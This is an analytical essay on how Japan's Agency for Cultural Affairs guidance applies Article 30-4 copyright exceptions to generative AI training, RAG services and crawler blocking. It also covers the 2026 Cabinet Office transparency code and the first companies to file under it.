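Japanese courts had decided almost no cases about generative AI when the Agency for Cultural Affairs started work on its guidance in 2023. In the General Understanding, the Legal Subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs therefore estimated how judges would apply Article 30-4. The subcommittee's 13 members were eight academics, four practising lawyers and a Tokyo District Court judge. It met seven times between 26 July 2023 and 29 February 2024. According to Ueno, the public consultation drew 24,938 comments, only 73 of them from organisations.

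The subcommittee explained in the General Understanding that the document is not binding because copyright concerns rights between private parties, so interpreting the Act is a matter for the courts. The subcommittee did not assess any existing AI product or propose changes to the law, and it expected to revise the text as cases accumulated. It recorded most of its disagreements in footnotes, so the main text looks more unanimous than the members were.

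On 31 July 2024 the Agency followed up with a checklist and guidance for people who had to apply this. Ueno thinks one passage in it misleads copyright owners on a point about databases, discussed below.

### Four developers

Suppose that four developers copy works in Japan to train image models, none of them with permission.

When a developer collects millions of pictures to train a general model, the General Understanding treats this as data analysis, so Article 30-4 applies. The number of pictures does not exceed what the purpose requires, because machine learning needs a lot of data. The article still applies if the developer hopes people will enjoy the model's output. If the model occasionally produces something close to a training picture, the earlier copying normally remains lawful. It may count against the developer if this happens "remarkably" often, unless users are deliberately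 prompting the model to do it. Ueno got the subcommittee to add the word "remarkably" after warning that companies might otherwise feel obliged to prevent even frequent overlaps.

A developer who fine-tunes an existing model on one illustrator's pictures so that it will reproduce them needs her permission. The copying still serves data analysis, but it also has an enjoyment purpose, and under the General Understanding any enjoyment purpose rules out Article 30-4. The subcommittee's example is deliberate overfitting, which means training a model so closely on its data that it reproduces that data.

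The answer is less certain if the developer only wants the illustrator's style. Style alone is not protected, but the subcommittee pointed out that a small set of works by one person may also share protected expression. A model meant to reproduce that expression would need permission, whatever the developer calls it. (A hobbyist who trains a model at home may be able to rely on the separate exception for private copying, but could not then pass the data set on under that exception.)

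If the fine-tuning infringes her copyright, the illustrator can seek an injunction, and damages if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. She may also be able to have her pictures removed from a data set that the developer is likely to use again. Courts would not normally order the developer to destroy the model, because a model is not usually a copy of the works it was trained on. The subcommittee made an exception for a model that very often produces output similar to those works, which a court might regard as a copy of them.

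A developer who copies a database sold for data analysis, whether online or on disc, falls under the proviso and needs a licence. The proviso may also cover a developer who avoids paying for a news archive's data feed by collecting the same articles from the public website. But the infringement concerns the database. In Ueno's reading, the journalists who wrote the individual articles gain no claim of their own, and the developer must have copied enough to reproduce the creative selection that makes the archive a protected database.

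In its checklist, the Agency told copyright owners that they could legally prevent unauthorised training by selling their collected works as a training database. Ueno objects that even owners who do this cannot use copyright in the individual works to stop the training.

The subcommittee wrote that companies should strictly refrain from knowingly training on pirated copies, but it did not conclude that doing so takes the training outside Article 30-4. It reasoned that developers often cannot tell whether a copy is lawful, and that unlawful copies range from whole manga on pirate sites to social media posts that quote slightly more than the law allows. Neither reason applies to a developer who knows the source is a pirate site.

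If a developer knowingly trains a model on pirated copies and the model later produces infringing pictures, a court is more likely to hold the developer responsible, and not only the user who typed the prompt. The risk is greatest where the developer fine-tuned the model on a few pirated works, knew that infringement was likely and could have prevented it. Some members would also have counted knowing use of pirated copies towards the proviso. Under the majority's position, a publisher has little to object to until the model produces something infringing.

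### Answer services and blocked sites

The General Understanding also applies a purpose test to the copies that RAG services search. Article 30-4 can cover the copying if the operator does not intend the answers to reproduce expression from the stored works. If the operator does, only Article 47-5 can cover it, and the portions shown must be minor and incidental to the service. An operator whose main business is supplying the content of articles would need permission even if each extract were short.

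The final text kept the draft's suggestion that the proviso may protect a site that blocks AI crawlers. The block matters only as evidence that the owner plans to sell a database for analysis, and a record of selling or licensing data would strengthen it. The subcommittee cited the New York Times and the Financial Times, which block training crawlers and license their articles separately. An illustrator's portfolio site would rarely fit this description.

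Some members thought even this limited protection went too far. They doubted that bypassing a block necessarily harms a future database, or that the proviso should apply even if it does.

### Whether training can have an enjoyment purpose

The argument against the subcommittee's approach is based on the wording of Article 30-4, which lists data analysis as a non-enjoyment use. Anyone who copies works for data analysis therefore arguably has a non-enjoyment purpose by definition, whatever other purposes they have. Ueno attributes this view to Echi and to Makiko Takabe, who spoke at a meeting of the parent Copyright Subdivision four days after the General Understanding came out.

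The best reply relies on Article 47-5, which lets services show parts of works only under certain conditions. If Article 30-4 already covered copying meant to lead to such output, those conditions would have little effect. Ueno finds the subcommittee's position understandable for this reason. It also seems the more natural reading of two provisions the Diet passed together.

Echi's view differs partly from the developers' because he would use the proviso against some training aimed at a single creator. The illustrator might therefore win under either approach, but the subcommittee's would require evidence of what the developer intended when copying her pictures, while the proviso would require evidence of harm to her interests. A judgment on a model fine-tuned on one artist's work would probably settle which approach is right. It would be less useful to owners whose works are among millions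 in a general data set, since few developers who train on such data sets intend to reproduce any particular picture.

### Whether lost demand is enough

Suppose the fine-tuned model never copies the illustrator's expression but produces thousands of pictures in her style, and she stops getting commissions. Most of the subcommittee thought the proviso would not apply. This is the only point on which the members included a minority view in the main text, after what Ueno describes as intense debate, and they attributed that view to "a certain number" of opinions.

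The minority had a reasonable textual argument. The proviso refers to the owner's "interests", which need not mean the same as losses from infringement. The subcommittee's own general test is whether a use conflicts with the market for the work or obstructs its potential future sales. A model built to replace one illustrator arguably does both. Echi and another scholar, Toshiya Kaneko, similarly argue that training specialised in one creator's works could damage future sales of those works. They consider the guidance too generous to developers.

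Ueno sides with the majority, and fears that a wider proviso could discourage developers from making specialised models. His strongest argument is a comparison with reverse engineering. Article 30-4 lets a programmer use the unprotected algorithms from a rival's software in a competing product, even if the rival loses sales. But the comparison may be imperfect, because the programmer still has to write the competing product, whereas a fine-tuned model can produce pictures in bulk as soon as training is finished.

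A court would have to decide whether lost demand of this kind counts at all before the illustrator's sales figures could matter. On the majority's view, those figures are irrelevant unless the output shares protected expression with her work. The subcommittee left open a claim under general tort law against someone who harms her business or personal interests by generating the pictures, but it also cited a 2011 Supreme Court decision that allows tort claims over the use of unprotected works only in special circumstances.

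### Whether the owner's refusal should count

The subcommittee argued that an owner's refusal should not have legal effect, because exceptions exist to allow use without the owner's consent. Letting a notice switch off an exception would defeat that purpose. The subcommittee also relied on the 2018 reasoning that non-enjoyment uses do not normally harm owners.

The best argument on the other side is that the 2018 reasoning has weakened because some copyright owners now sell access for training. Copying without permission can therefore cost them a sale even when nobody reads the copy. Under the guidance, this loss counts for databases but not for individual works, so a refusal carries more weight from a newspaper with an archive to license than from an illustrator who does not want to take part.

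Respecting refusals has also become easier. In 2024 the subcommittee noted that a site could block known AI crawlers by name, or all crawlers at once, but could not block all AI training crawlers while still allowing other crawlers. ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have announced support for a common robots.txt signal that does roughly this. An Anthropic employee also promised support, but in a personal capacity.

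A Japanese court could extend the protection for databases, but a general right to refuse would almost certainly need an amendment. The subcommittee found it difficult to read such a right into the current Act, and the article's history supports that view.

### Whether owners should be paid

The subcommittee rejected a compulsory payment scheme under the Copyright Act for much the same reasons. If data analysis does not normally harm the interests that copyright protects, it is hard to explain in theory what the payment would compensate for. The subcommittee instead suggested encouraging payment through the market.

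Creators can answer that this assumes what they dispute. By the subcommittee's account, the Diet removed the need for permission for uses that would not greatly affect the market for works. If generative AI does greatly affect that market, the case for free use is weaker than it was in 2018. This seems a fair argument for asking the Diet to reconsider the law, but a less convincing one about the present law, because Article 30-4 applies without any payment. Better evidence about lost income and licensing deals would help, but the Diet would still have to decide who should bear the loss.

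### Whether owners should be told

A copyright owner who sues can ask the court to order disclosure of training data. The General Understanding mentions this option and adds that the owner may not need it if the output is very similar to the work. Before a lawsuit, the owner has had no comparable way to find out what a developer used.

The AI Act of 2025 (also known as the AI Promotion Act) did not fill this gap. It does not change the copyright exception or specifically require companies to list their training data. When the government proposed the Principle Code, the business association JANE asked which article of the Act the Code was based on. The final version still refers only to the "spirit" of the Act.

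The code came from the Cabinet Office's study group on intellectual property in the age of AI, which first met in October 2023 and resumed its work two years later. A consultation from December 2025 to January 2026 brought 2,161 comments, 99 of them from organisations, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. Some respondents wanted the code to be compulsory, or wanted legislation if enough companies ignored it. The Japan Internet Providers Association supported transparency in principle but objected that publishing a model's architecture would give away the developer's intellectual property. In April 2026 the study group received papers from publishers, broadcasters and the record industry, among others.

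The government published the final code on 25 August 2026, as the National Diet Library records. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in Japan, including foreign ones, but not to those that only do research. The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, a provisional English translation, sets out three principles:

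- Companies publish a summary of their models, the types of training data, their crawlers and their measures to protect intellectual property. The measures include respecting paywalls and robots.txt, avoiding pirate sites and keeping training logs for a certain period.
- Someone who is in a legal dispute over their works, or preparing for one, can ask whether the training data included a particular web address.
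- A user whose AI output resembles something online can ask the same about that page, but must supply the prompt and promise not to use the answer in litigation.

For example, an illustrator who finds an AI picture resembling her own can give the company the address of her gallery page, and the company may tell her whether it crawled that site. She cannot ask it to search its training data for her picture, so she will not learn whether it got a copy from somewhere else.

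The code is not legally binding. A company that declines to follow a principle is supposed to explain why, but it need not disclose trade secrets or sensitive security information. In one of the Cabinet Office's sample disclosures, a company withholds a business partner's name because of a confidentiality agreement. After the consultation, officials added statements that the code is not binding and does not force companies to reveal secrets, and the software group BSA welcomed both. But officials also dropped a proposed exception for open-source software that companies and rights holders had both questioned.

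At the study group's meeting on 18 August, Atsushi Okada, a lawyer who had helped with the LDP's white papers, doubted that companies would volunteer information to someone about to sue them. According to the minutes of AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), officials replied that some companies abroad had disclosed data in lawsuits without being forced to, and that the officials would have to consider legislation if experience showed a need for it.

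The Cabinet Office began accepting filings on 26 October 2026. Five companies filed that day: Google, ABEJA, SB Intuitions, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs, according to *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026), a news report based on the official list and the companies' statements. OpenAI, whose video generator had caused the row a year earlier, was not among them.

Google published the general summary but declined to answer questions about individual web addresses. It argued that its models do not store their training data or the addresses, that it has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a given page, and that answering might reveal trade secrets or security information. The first reason is not very relevant, because the question is about what went into the training data, and a company could keep a record of that outside the model. The second is more relevant,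 though Google gave no date for building a reliable system.

ABEJA also refused, saying it does not hold the addresses from which its training data came. SB Intuitions agreed to answer both kinds of question as far as it judges reasonable, given its records. So even on the first day, an illustrator's access to the only part of the code that might help her learn something about her own work depended on which company she asked.

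The Cabinet Office will not judge whether these explanations are good enough. Under its filing form, it checks only that a company is in business and has posted its statement, and it does not answer queries from third parties. An owner who gets no answer can still ask a court for an order to produce documents, but must first have a case to bring.
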